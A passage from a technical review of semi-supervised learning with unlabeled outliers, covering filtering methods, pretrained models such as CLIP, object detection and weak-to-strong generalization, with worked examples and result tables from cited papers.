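The two groups disagree about how UAGreg compares with DAC. UAGreg is an earlier method by Kong and others that uses a graph of similar images to help identify outliers. On CIFAR-100 with 20 seen classes and five labels per class, Kong and colleagues report 52.1% for UAGreg and 53.8% for DAC, while Chen and colleagues report 57.9% and 53.3%. IOMatch's lead over FixMatch is more dependable. Chen and colleagues found IOMatch ahead in all 11 of their settings, though on the animal task its lead shrank from 6.2 points with five labels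 per class to 0.1 points with 25.

*Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) includes an outside test of CaliMatch, which calibrates both the classifier and an OpenMatch-style detector. The test uses imbalanced unlabeled pools, which CaliMatch wasn't designed for. But the imbalance stays the same as the number of labels grows, so the change in results from 10 to 25 labels per class shows how much each method depends on labels.

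| Seen-class accuracy, with variation between runs | 10 labels per class | 25 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FreeMatch | 64.5% ± 6.5 | 75.7% ± 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, IOMatch | 67.3% ± 5.1 | 77.2% ± 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CaliMatch | 51.3% ± 10.7 | 67.8% ± 0.2 |
| SVHN, FreeMatch | 89.1% ± 2.3 | 89.8% ± 2.5 |
| SVHN, IOMatch | 88.0% ± 2.9 | 90.8% ± 1.5 |
| SVHN, CaliMatch | 55.6% ± 14.8 | 90.7% ± 1.7 |

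On house numbers (SVHN), CaliMatch is as good as the other methods with 25 labels per class but more than 30 points worse with 10, much like OpenMatch's collapse on the animal task. Calibration doesn't seem to remove the dependence on labels. With 10 labels per class, CaliMatch's results also vary so much between runs that a single run could produce a good classifier or a very poor one.

The same experiments give little support for specialized methods in general. In ten comparisons, the hub-and-spoke method was significantly better than OpenMatch nine times, IOMatch seven times, CaliMatch five times and FixMatch only three times. Class imbalance probably explains some of this, since outlier detectors tend to confuse rare seen classes with unseen ones.

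### Choosing settings and checkpoints

Every method has settings, and researchers usually choose them with labeled images that a real user wouldn't have. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues pointed out that a standard benchmark on SVHN used 1,000 labels for training and about 7,000 for validation. Someone who had 8,000 labels would train on most of them. Saito and colleagues used a validation set as large as the labeled training set in their 50-label CIFAR runs and on ImageNet-30, where each set had 2,600 images.

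Oliver and colleagues estimated how many images a reliable choice takes. For n validation images, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured error V̄ is likely to be from the true error E[V]:

$$P\big(|\bar V-E[V]|<p\big)>1-2e^{-2np^2}$$

For a 95% chance of coming within one percentage point of the true error rate, p is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.95. This gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400, which the paper rounds to nearly 20,000. The inequality holds for any error rate, so it overstates the number of labeled examples needed for an accurate model. At 90% accuracy, the usual normal approximation gives about 3,500.

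| Validation images | 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Approximate 95% margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 11.1 points | 4.8 points |
| 300 (50 for each of six animals) | 7.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 2,600 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 18,400 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |

With 300 images, even the smaller margin exceeds DAC's largest lead over the best standard method in the comparison by Kong and colleagues.

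Oliver and colleagues trained models on 1,000 SVHN labels and compared each method with the Π-model on ten separate validation sets of the same size. When these sets were a tenth of the size of the training set, the differences varied too much to separate the methods. This happened even though two models tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, which should make the difference between them easier to measure than either error. Cross-validation reduces this variation, but it multiplies the amount of training, and they thought it might still not be enough.

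The validation set in the OpenMatch experiments also contained no outliers. This is realistic, because a user has no labels for unseen classes, but it means the validation score doesn't measure how well a model detects outliers. In Fan and colleagues' tests of SSB, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.5 barely changed accuracy (92.28% to 92.35%) but reduced AUROC from 97.4% to 92.6%, so choosing the threshold by accuracy alone would have picked the worse outlier detector.

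Kong and colleagues report each method's best result over all epochs to treat slow and fast learners equally. This favors methods whose accuracy fluctuates. If accuracy varied independently around a stable level over 256 epochs, the highest value would be about 2.8 standard deviations above that level. A method with a standard deviation of 0.3 points would gain 0.8 points, and one with a standard deviation of 1.5 would gain 4.2. Successive epochs resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller, but it could still change the order of methods that are a point or two apart. It can't explain OpenMatch's collapse, since the 47.3% is already the average of its best epochs.

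Chen and colleagues instead chose checkpoints by validation accuracy. With 25 labels per class on the animal task, the best methods were nearly tied, with IOMatch at 93.6%, FixMatch at 93.5% and DAC at 93.0%.

A user with few labels can still detect a collapse, because thirty held-out images would usually be enough to tell a model with 47% accuracy from one with 86%. Checking what share of the unlabeled pool the filter accepts is even simpler, since it needs no labels. In the ablation by Fan and colleagues, the untuned filter accepted 0.29% of the unlabeled images. Unless almost the whole pool is outliers, a share that low means the filter is discarding inliers.

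## Pretrained models, object detection and text

The outlier detectors described so far had to learn what each known class looks like from a few labeled images. A pretrained network starts with features learned from a much larger collection, so it needs fewer labels to learn the classes. This could make outliers easier to detect. It could also make the unlabeled data unnecessary, which would remove the problem of handling outliers in it.

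In 2018, Oliver and colleagues found that a pretrained network could beat semi-supervised learning on CIFAR-10. They trained their usual network on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images. Its error was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best of five semi-supervised methods, which also used 41,000 unlabeled images. They had tuned each of those methods extensively but did no extra tuning for the pretrained network. However, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share many classes, and when the researchers removed 252 similar classes from ImageNet, the error rose to 12.91%, about level with the best semi-supervised method. Pretraining on ImageNet gave no convincing result on house numbers, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. Pretrained models have become much stronger since then, and comparisons from 2025 mostly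 give similar results.

### Fine-tuning on the labels alone

*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) started from two pretrained models: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. It used six tasks on which the unmodified features do poorly, including satellite images, eye disease and counting objects, with 1 to 80 labels per class. On average, fine-tuning on the labeled images alone matched or beat FixMatch, FlexMatch and two newer semi-supervised methods. Changing only a small part of the network's parameters, a common way to protect pretrained features, improved both approaches and left them about equal.

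These pools contained no unseen classes, so the semi-supervised methods had nearly ideal conditions, yet they gained little. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training on the combined pseudo-labels of several fine-tuned models, which reduced the need for selection. In a mixed pool, training without selection would give every outlier a pseudo-label. Zhang's team also chose settings without labeled validation images, by ranking each configuration on seven measures computed from unlabeled images. This avoids relying on a small validation set, but outliers in a mixed pool would affect the measures.

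*Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison on unlabeled pools that contain unseen classes. The CLIP models in it never use the pool, so images from those classes can't affect them. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". The tuned version replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from the labeled images. The table gives seen-class accuracy.

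| Seen classes from | Labels per class | FixMatch | IOMatch | DWD-SL | CLIP, no labels | CLIP, tuned on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 78.9% | 77.7% | 80.1% | 79.3% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-30 | 50 | 70.1% | 79.2% | 82.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 82.8% | 87.7% | 91.7% |

DWD-SL is an open-set method that creates extra training images with a diffusion model. The semi-supervised results look low. Kong and colleagues got 87.7% from FixMatch on ImageNet-30 with 65 labels per class. In the CIFAR-10 row, the unlabeled pool was all of CIFAR-100, which has almost no images of the seen classes. But even Kong and colleagues' best result on ImageNet-30, 92.1%, is well below what CLIP gets there without any labels.

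CLIP's advantage depends on image size. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 task, with 32×32-pixel images, 4,000 labels and no outliers, FixMatch reached 95.7% accuracy and tuned CLIP 93.9%. When Lv and colleagues shrank the images in another dataset, STL-10, the accuracy of CLIP without labels fell from 97.4% at the original 96×96 pixels to 83.4% at 32×32 and 49.3% at 16×16.

Among ready-made approaches, these results favor CLIP on ordinary photographs of reasonable size. They don't show whether pseudo-labeling would improve CLIP, because the semi-supervised methods used other networks. *Semi-Supervised Adaptation of Vision-Language Models for Image Classification* (2026) applies pseudo-labeling to CLIP for satellite scenes. Its method, SE-CLIP, reached 95.07%, 6.21 points above the strongest competing semi-supervised method. The paper attributes the lead to CLIP's features, so the contribution of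 the pseudo-labels is unclear.

### Outliers and class names

CLIP divides the similarities between an image and the class texts by a temperature, typically about 0.01, and then applies a softmax, so small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. Suppose a photograph of a fox has similarities of 0.27 to "cat", 0.24 to "dog" and 0.19 to "horse". The probability of "cat" is then 0.952, so the fox passes a threshold of 0.95 as a cat. Adding the class name "fox", with a similarity of 0.31, lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.02 and gives "fox" 0.98. A user who knows which other classes are in the unlabeled pool can therefore add their names and reject many outliers without labeling any images.

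The results of Lv and colleagues suggest that CLIP can classify larger images well from class names alone. Given the names of all the ImageNet-100 classes, half of which counted as unseen, it classified 87.7% of the images correctly without further training. On the small images of CIFAR-100, it classified only 46.0% correctly. Lv and colleagues also argue that broad class names, such as "device", confuse CLIP. They base this on a version of ImageNet with 127 merged classes, but the CLIP results listed for it are identical to those for an imbalanced CIFAR-100, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

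Pretrained models that are not given the names of the unseen classes detect outliers better than earlier methods, but still accept many of them. *LoFT* fine-tuned CIFAR-100 classifiers from CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, using a version of the dataset with unequal class sizes, and used softmax confidence as the outlier score. The table compares OpenCLIP with OCL, an earlier outlier detection method for unequal class sizes. By convention, the false positive rate is the share of outliers that pass a cut-off accepting 95% of inliers.

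| Outliers | AUROC, OCL | AUROC, OpenCLIP | False positive rate, OCL | False positive rate, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 57.4% |
| House numbers | 78.6% | 90.7% | 86.4% | 41.0% |
| Textures | 75.9% | 91.3% | 70.0% | 38.3% |
| Average of six sets | 73.6% | 86.5% | 81.9% | 54.6% |

If 40% of a pool were outliers and 95% of the accepted inliers had the right label, then at the average false positive rates, 60% of all accepted labels would be correct with OCL and 69% with OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP does better, but almost a third of its accepted labels would still be wrong.

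*LoFT* gives a geometric reason for expecting much better rejection. It treats the region in which the model accepts an image as class k as a cap on a sphere in d dimensions, with an angle θ_k from its center to its edge. The probability that a random outlier lands in the cap is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d}{2}\cos^2\theta_k\Big)$$

Pretraining groups each class tightly, which makes θ_k smaller. With d = 512 and an angle of 75°, the bound is about 4 in 100 million. The measured rates are far higher because the bound assumes that outliers point in random directions, and real ones don't. For example, a fox's features lie near those of cats.

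### Pseudo-labels with missing class names

*Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests how pseudo-labeling affects CLIP when the unlabeled pool contains classes missing from CLIP's list of class names. Unlike in open-set learning, there are no labeled images. CLIP labels the pool using the incomplete list, and training adjusts the prompts to fit the confident pseudo-labels. At test time, CLIP gets every class name. The table gives accuracy over all classes, averaged over eight datasets.

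| Method | 20% of names missing | 30% of names missing |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| FPL (most confident images for each class) | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| GRIP (the same, adding more images in each round) | 52.5% | 49.9% |
| MCM (built on outlier detection) | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| M-Tuning | 56.1% | 55.2% |
| LSR | 58.5% | 57.7% |

Qin and colleagues, who proposed LSR, tested nine existing adaptation methods with 30% of the class names missing. On average, seven did worse than CLIP without training, and the other two beat it by less than half a point. GRIP's average was lower than FPL's, as one would expect if repeated rounds of pseudo-labeling assign more images from unnamed classes to the named ones. On satellite images, however, GRIP reached 62.6% with 20% of the names missing, compared with 54.5% for untrained CLIP.

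LSR adds extra class names that images from unnamed classes can match. It trains a small network to turn each image into a sequence of artificial words, groups the sequences for the whole pool into twice as many clusters as there are named classes, and drops the smallest clusters. The remaining clusters serve as these extra names during training. They resemble the "none of these" class in IOMatch, but there are many of them instead of one. On six datasets with 40% of the names missing, CLIP scored 55.2% without further training, 55.5% with pseudo-labels for the named classes only, and 57.5% when the extra clusters were added. Qin and colleagues also found that LSR beat the simpler method of adding names from WordNet, a large dictionary of related words.

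### Labels arranged in a hierarchy

Broader labels can also be tested on pretrained features. For example, if the seen breeds under "dog" are poodle and beagle, "dog" is still a correct label for a whippet in the unlabeled pool.

*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* builds such labels on unmodified DINOv2 features. Each level of the class tree has its own classifier, and together the classifiers produce one probability distribution over all the nodes. Seen classes are leaves, and an image from an unseen class belongs at the inner node that is its closest known ancestor. An ordinary confidence threshold on a single node doesn't work well, because higher confidence went with higher accuracy only for images that the model placed at a leaf, not for those it placed at an inner node.

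The method therefore adds up the probabilities in a whole branch. An image gets the pseudo-label c if

$$\sum_{c'\in\mathrm{Subtree}(c)}p(c'\mid x)>\tau$$

where Subtree(c) contains the node c and everything below it, and τ is 0.95. Suppose the model gives the whippet 0.62 for "dog, but no known breed", 0.30 for "beagle", 0.05 for "poodle" and 0.03 for the rest of the tree. No single node reaches 0.95, but the dog branch has 0.97, so the whippet gets the label "dog" and no breed. A poodle that the model can't tell from a beagle would get the same label, and it would be correct too.

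During training, the model also gradually places outliers deeper in the tree, until the whippet is labeled a beagle. The researchers noticed that correct labels at a node mostly arrive in an early wave and wrong ones follow later. Their method, age-gating, counts how many images enter each node per epoch and closes the node to new images when that number falls below 1% of its first peak. On a dataset of wildlife species, suitable settings let through about 80% of the assignments and only about 10% of the wrong ones.

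The wildlife data has 721 seen and 289 unseen species. The table gives the average number of steps in the tree between the predicted node and the correct one, so lower is better.

| Training | Seen, 10 labels per class | Unseen, 10 labels | Seen, 50 labels | Unseen, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FixMatch-style pseudo-labels at each level | 0.86 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
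| Threshold on single nodes | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Branch labels with age-gating | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

With pretraining and 50 labels per class, FixMatch-style pseudo-labels improved results on seen species and worsened them on unseen ones, as they do in networks trained from scratch. This is direct evidence that pretraining does not settle the dispute. With 10 labels per class, the pseudo-labels worsened results on both. Branch labels avoided the trade-off between seen and unseen species, but improved results on seen species only when there were enough labels.

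With 20 labels per class, the method had an average distance of 0.69 over seen and unseen species, slightly better than the 0.71 of a model trained on the labels of all the inliers. But training on 50 labels per class alone already gave 0.72, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. On a tree built from ImageNet, the gain over single-node labels was only 0.01 with 50 labels per class. The method also needs a tree that matches visible differences, and the unseen test classes were the same ones as in the unlabeled pool.

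### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. One aerial photograph may show both vehicles, which are labeled, and ships, which aren't, so discarding the whole photograph would also discard the vehicles. Detectors also have a "background" option, so they don't have to give every region a seen class. They still classify ships as vehicles because ships look much more like labeled objects than like empty ground.

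Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Supervised Object Detection with Uncurated Unlabeled Data for Remote Sensing Images*, filter boxes instead of images. For each seen class, they keep the features of the 100 most recent labeled objects in a queue. A new box with predicted class c is compared with its five nearest neighbors in that class's queue, and its outlier score is one minus their average cosine similarity. The filter drops the box if the score is above

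$$\tau_c=\mu_c+\beta\,\sigma_c$$

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that the labeled objects of class c get when compared with one another. β rises from 1 to 2 during training, so the filter becomes less strict as the features improve. If vehicles have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the cut-off moves from 0.25 to 0.30. A ship with a score of 0.35 never gets through, while an unusual vehicle with 0.28 gets in later.

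They tested this on DIOR, a set of aerial photographs with 20 classes, and treated ten of the classes as seen. They trained the detector on 3,000 labeled images and added unlabeled images in three stages. The table gives average precision, which is higher when the predicted classes are correct and the boxes are well placed. The share of unseen objects is calculated over all objects in the labeled and unlabeled images.

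| Unlabeled images | Unseen objects | No filter | Higher confidence threshold | Feature filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.6% | – | – |
| Only seen objects | 0% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 39.2% |
| Also images with both kinds | 28.6% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 41.5% |
| Also images with only unseen objects | 63.2% | 34.5% | 35.2% | 42.7% |

Raising the confidence threshold barely helped. The last stage adds about 33,000 objects from unseen classes and none from seen classes, so it isolates the harm from outliers. Without a filter, precision fell by 2.7 points, to just below the level reached by training on the labeled data alone. With the feature filter, it rose by 1.2 points, perhaps because images without objects from seen classes are useful examples of background.

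When Liu and colleagues swapped the seen and unseen classes, only 36.8% of the objects were unseen. The detector then scored 38.2% using all the images without a filter, compared with 35.1% using the labels alone. Unlabeled images also helped without a filter when there were many more labels. A detector trained on all of DIOR's labels scored 45.7%, and adding unlabeled images from DOTA, another aerial dataset with partly different classes, raised this to 48.3% without a filter and 49.5% with one.

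Pretrained features helped here too, but less than features from the detector itself. A filter based on DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, reached 41.5% in the hardest stage of the first test, compared with 42.7% for the feature queues. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to DINO's training on ordinary photographs and to the widely varying sizes of objects in aerial images. This 2023 study comes from one research group and uses one pair of aerial datasets, so it is weak evidence about newer detectors or street scenes.

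Another way to use aerial images is to learn from unseen classes without labeling them. Pereira, dos Santos and Najman (2026), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation*, learn features from all the pixels of an image without labels, spread the labels of a few known pixels to similar neighbors, and mark pixels that fit no known class as unknown. Because feature learning uses no labels, outliers can't be mislabeled at that stage, but they can still get a wrong class in the final step.

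### Text

There is much less evidence on text. The basic problem should carry over because text classifiers usually end in the same softmax. Suppose a bank has labeled some customer requests as "lost card", "balance" or "transfer", and its unlabeled messages include requests to close an account. A classifier could easily label "Close my account and send the money to my other bank" as "transfer" with high confidence, because the message shares most of its meaning with a transfer request.

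The 2025 experiments by He and colleagues directly tested unseen topics in news articles, but the results were too erratic to support either side. News topics are also a poor guide to short requests, where a single word can change the intent. That sensitivity is also a problem for FixMatch. A flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but deleting or replacing a word can turn one request into another, so the pseudo-label may no longer be correct for the heavily altered copy.

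A useful experiment would compare a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the labeled requests alone with the same model trained on pseudo-labels as well. It would add unseen intents to the pool while keeping the number of seen ones constant. The same comparison is needed for CLIP, which Lv and colleagues tested without the unlabeled images and Qin and colleagues tested without labels. *LoFT* trains such models on both, with outliers in the pool, and reports better accuracy than earlier methods with only 10% of the unlabeled data. But better accuracy than other methods doesn't show how much the unlabeled data improves on training with labels alone.

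## When a weak supervisor labels inputs it does not understand

In the methods described so far, a model labels its own training data. A similar problem arises when a separate supervisor labels inputs outside its competence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who is used to scans from one type of machine and misreads scans from another. A model trained on those readings may learn the radiologist's mistakes.

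### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable pretrained model (the strong student) trains on labels from a less capable model (the weak supervisor). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a stand-in for a problem they expect in the future, when people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. In the experiments, a small model takes the place of the person and a larger one takes the place of the future system. The supervisor doesn't need to teach the student new skills if its labels can bring out what the student learned in pretraining.

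Each experiment compares three models. The supervisor trains on correct labels, the student trains on the supervisor's labels for other inputs, and a copy of the student trains on correct labels to show the best result to expect. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{student with correct labels}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student trained on its labels 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A negative fraction means that the student did worse than its supervisor.

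On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, models trained on a weaker model's labels usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

Later work has partly explained these gains. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyzed a simple model where the student learns easy features from the supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for hard ones. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, found that the gain depends on how many inputs contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can learn, and a hard one, which only the student can. The supervisor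 labels such an input correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student can then connect the hard pattern to the correct label. An input with no pattern that the supervisor has learned can't help in this way.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unseen classes

A weak supervisor can only label inputs using what it has learned. Just as the animal classifier calls a fox a cat, a small model trained on school science will still pick an answer to a question about quantum chemistry. Its confidence is also least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) makes this point about language models, whose confidence scores are often high even when their answers are wrong. A threshold on such a score therefore can't reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

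When a weak supervisor doesn't understand a question, the correct answer is usually still among the available labels. One of the options in a multiple-choice question is normally right, whereas "cat", "dog" and "horse" are all wrong for a fox. The question is hard, but it doesn't belong to an unseen class, and a supervisor that guesses on yes/no questions will be right about half the time. However, if a reviewer sorts AI outputs into three known kinds of harm, an output with a fourth kind has no correct label.

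The supervisor also labels the data only once and never trains on those labels, so it avoids the confirmation bias that affects FixMatch. The student can still learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data.

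The loop can return if the student trains on its own predictions. Burns and colleagues added a loss that makes the student more confident in its predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. Each training target is usually an equal mix of the supervisor's label and a pseudo-label, the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. With the GPT-2-level supervisor, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks to nearly 80%. Self-labeling can work well here because the student may already be able to answer correctly, whereas a classifier trained from scratch on 25 photographs per class has learned little beyond those examples.

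The student's knowledge also limits how many errors it copies. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though training pushed them to imitate the supervisor. Burns and colleagues caution that avoiding the supervisor's errors may be easier in their experiments than with future systems. Their students had read human-written text that shows how to do such tasks well, and such text may not exist for abilities beyond human level. Future systems may also be better at predicting what a person would say, which would make human errors easier to imitate.

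### Where the wrong labels are

The share of correct labels among those accepted follows the same formula as before, with one extra quantity. Let o now be the share of unfamiliar inputs, a and b the shares of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that pass the threshold, and c and c′ the shares of accepted labels that are correct in each group. Then

$$P=\frac{(1-o)\,a\,c+o\,b\,c'}{(1-o)\,a+o\,b}$$

With unseen classes, c′ is zero. Suppose a supervisor labels 600 familiar and 400 unfamiliar questions, and 480 of the familiar and 160 of the unfamiliar ones pass the threshold. If the accepted labels are correct for 95% of the familiar questions and 55% of the unfamiliar ones, then 456 + 88 = 544 of the 640 accepted labels are correct, or 85%. Unfamiliar questions make up a quarter of those accepted but account for 72 of the 96 errors, or three quarters.

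| Treatment of the 160 accepted unfamiliar inputs | Labels used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the supervisor's labels | 640 | 85% |
| Drop all of them | 480 | 95% |
| Use the student's answers, if 75% of these are right | 640 | 90% |
| Keep the labels, but suppose the inputs belong to unseen classes | 640 | 71% |

Errors concentrated in one kind of input may do more harm than the same number scattered at random, because the student can learn them as a rule. In early tests by Burns and colleagues, students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument that the student inherits only the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one for a given student.

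*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must be both accurate and well calibrated. The two results are compatible because a bound still allows equally accurate supervisors to produce different students.

### Supervisors labeling data unlike their training data

Burns and colleagues assumed that the supervisor's training data and the data it labels come from the same source. Jeon and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and their student was a stronger network pretrained without labels. The supervisor labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. The classes stayed the same, so each unfamiliar input still had a correct label among the classes the supervisor knew.

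On clean photographs, the student recovered 74% of the gap. On 11 of the 19 corruptions, it did worse than its supervisor, but by less than two points. The supervisor was right on at most 23% of the images in those 11 cases. The student fell further short of its own accuracy with correct labels, which was between 31% and 49%.

Their method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much to trust each. The training target for an input is a weighted average of the supervisors' predictions, with weights θ₁ to θ_M that add up to one. The student first trains with equal weights on inputs where all the supervisors agree. It then trains on every input while the weights change too. With the student held fixed, the loss is

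$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i\,C_i$$

where C_i is the average cross-entropy between supervisor i's labels and the student's predictions. Lowering this loss moves weight toward the supervisor that agrees most with the student. Without the first stage, this could simply favor whichever supervisor happened to resemble an untrained student.

The table gives accuracy with AlexNet as the supervisor. The three supervisors differ only in their random seeds.

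| Data that the supervisor labels | Supervisor | Student, one supervisor | Student, three with equal weights | Student, RAVEN | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue images from new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from other years | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
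| ImageNet, no change of source | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

The learned weights scored 1.5 to 3.4 points higher than equal weights on the three shifted datasets, but RAVEN was still 24 to 42 points below training on correct labels. RAVEN helped even less on medical exam questions. The supervisor, trained on Indian exams, labeled 25.7% of the American questions correctly. A student with 70 billion parameters reached 27.6% with one supervisor, 27.7% with RAVEN and 36.4% with correct labels.

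RAVEN comes closest to limiting the weight of doubtful data. But it weights supervisors rather than inputs, so an image that all three supervisors mislabel in the same way keeps its full influence. Jeon and colleagues also tried giving each supervisor a separate weight on each input, but this did worse. They acknowledge that different random seeds may not capture the variety of human annotators, particularly where expertise matters.

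Unlabeled data can also contain only familiar kinds of input, but in different proportions from the supervisor's training data. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied data in which most images share a misleading feature. For example, most waterbirds appear over water, and the exceptions form the minority group. For a linear model, they proved that the student's gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows between the minority's share of the supervisor's training data and its share of the data the supervisor labels. The student may then fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited data. Experiments on four image datasets showed the same trend. If the supervisor had learned from skewed data, giving it a more balanced set to label reduced the student's gain.

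Their remedy trains the student once, keeps the inputs on which the student is most confident, and retrains it on those with the loss

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where p is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label and q is between 0 and 1. The slope of this loss is pᑫ times the slope of the ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.04 has only a fifth of its usual pull. The method thus combines a filter with lower weights for doubtful labels, and it improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The relative gain averaged between 4% and 12%, depending on the dataset.

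When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, the filter removed a larger share of the minority group than of the majority. Discarding less familiar inputs therefore seems to have helped, and worst-group accuracy on the waterbird data rose by 21% in relative terms.

### Withholding doubtful labels

The most common response to weak labels is to filter them. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) found that dropping the labels with the highest uncertainty improved the student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested filters on data unlike the supervisor's usual material, with mixed results. Their trust function is a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They train it on a labeled source dataset and then use it to score labels on other data.

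In one test, the trust function was trained on grade-school math problems and then scored a supervisor's answers to about 7,500 harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each filter chose 500 of the answered problems to train a larger student from another model family.

| Labels used to train the student | Accuracy on 500 MATH test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Supervisor's answers, chosen at random | 43.0% |
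| Answers to which the supervisor gave the highest probability | 41.3% |
| Answers for which the supervisor reported the highest confidence | 44.2% |
| Answers with the highest trust scores | 51.1% |
| Correct answers | 51.7% |

With 500 test problems, gaps of two or three points could be chance. But neither confidence filter did better than no training at all, while training with the trust scores worked nearly as well as training on correct answers. Like the open-set filters, the method withholds labels, and like the repaired scores, it learns a better measure of reliability. On chess puzzles, however, the filter based on the supervisor's probabilities beat it for one of eight students.

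The trust function transfers to some data much better than to others. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and applied it to five other question sets. The average AUROC, here the probability that a correct label scores higher than a wrong one, was 92%. It was above 99% on three of the sets, but this may overstate how well the function transfers, because MMLU's training questions include some from ARC and OpenBookQA, the sources of those three sets. On the other two, AUROC was 85% and 76%. A trust function trained on chess moves and applied to exam questions scored 55.6%, close to chance.

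A user with a few correct labels for the new data can set the threshold more carefully. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the user can also apply Hoeffding's inequality to those labels to compute an upper bound that the true error rate among accepted labels is unlikely to exceed. Oliver and colleagues applied the same inequality to validation sets.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used this bound to keep 16% of a pool, with an error rate below 10% among the kept labels. But the bound covers all accepted labels together. In the invented example above, it would reflect the overall error rate of 15%, not the 45% error rate among accepted labels on unfamiliar inputs.

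Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had more success with a confidence filter. The supervisor, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, answered each math question ten times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. Training a 70-billion-parameter student only on consistent answers raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 75.2% to 80.3%. On MATH, the student trained on filtered labels reached about 34%. The paper lists 18.2% without the filter, but the recovered gap it reports implies 27.2%, so the filter probably added about seven points. Agreement among ten answers may be a better measure of confidence than the probability of a single answer, though Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used different models.

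Raising the filter's threshold lowered the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and reduced the share of counting and probability questions from 10.8% to 4.3%. Beyond a certain point, the student got worse even though its labels were more often correct. This resembles over-rejection, because the filter discards questions that are hard for the supervisor, and the student needs some of them to learn to solve hard problems.

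### Replacing doubtful labels

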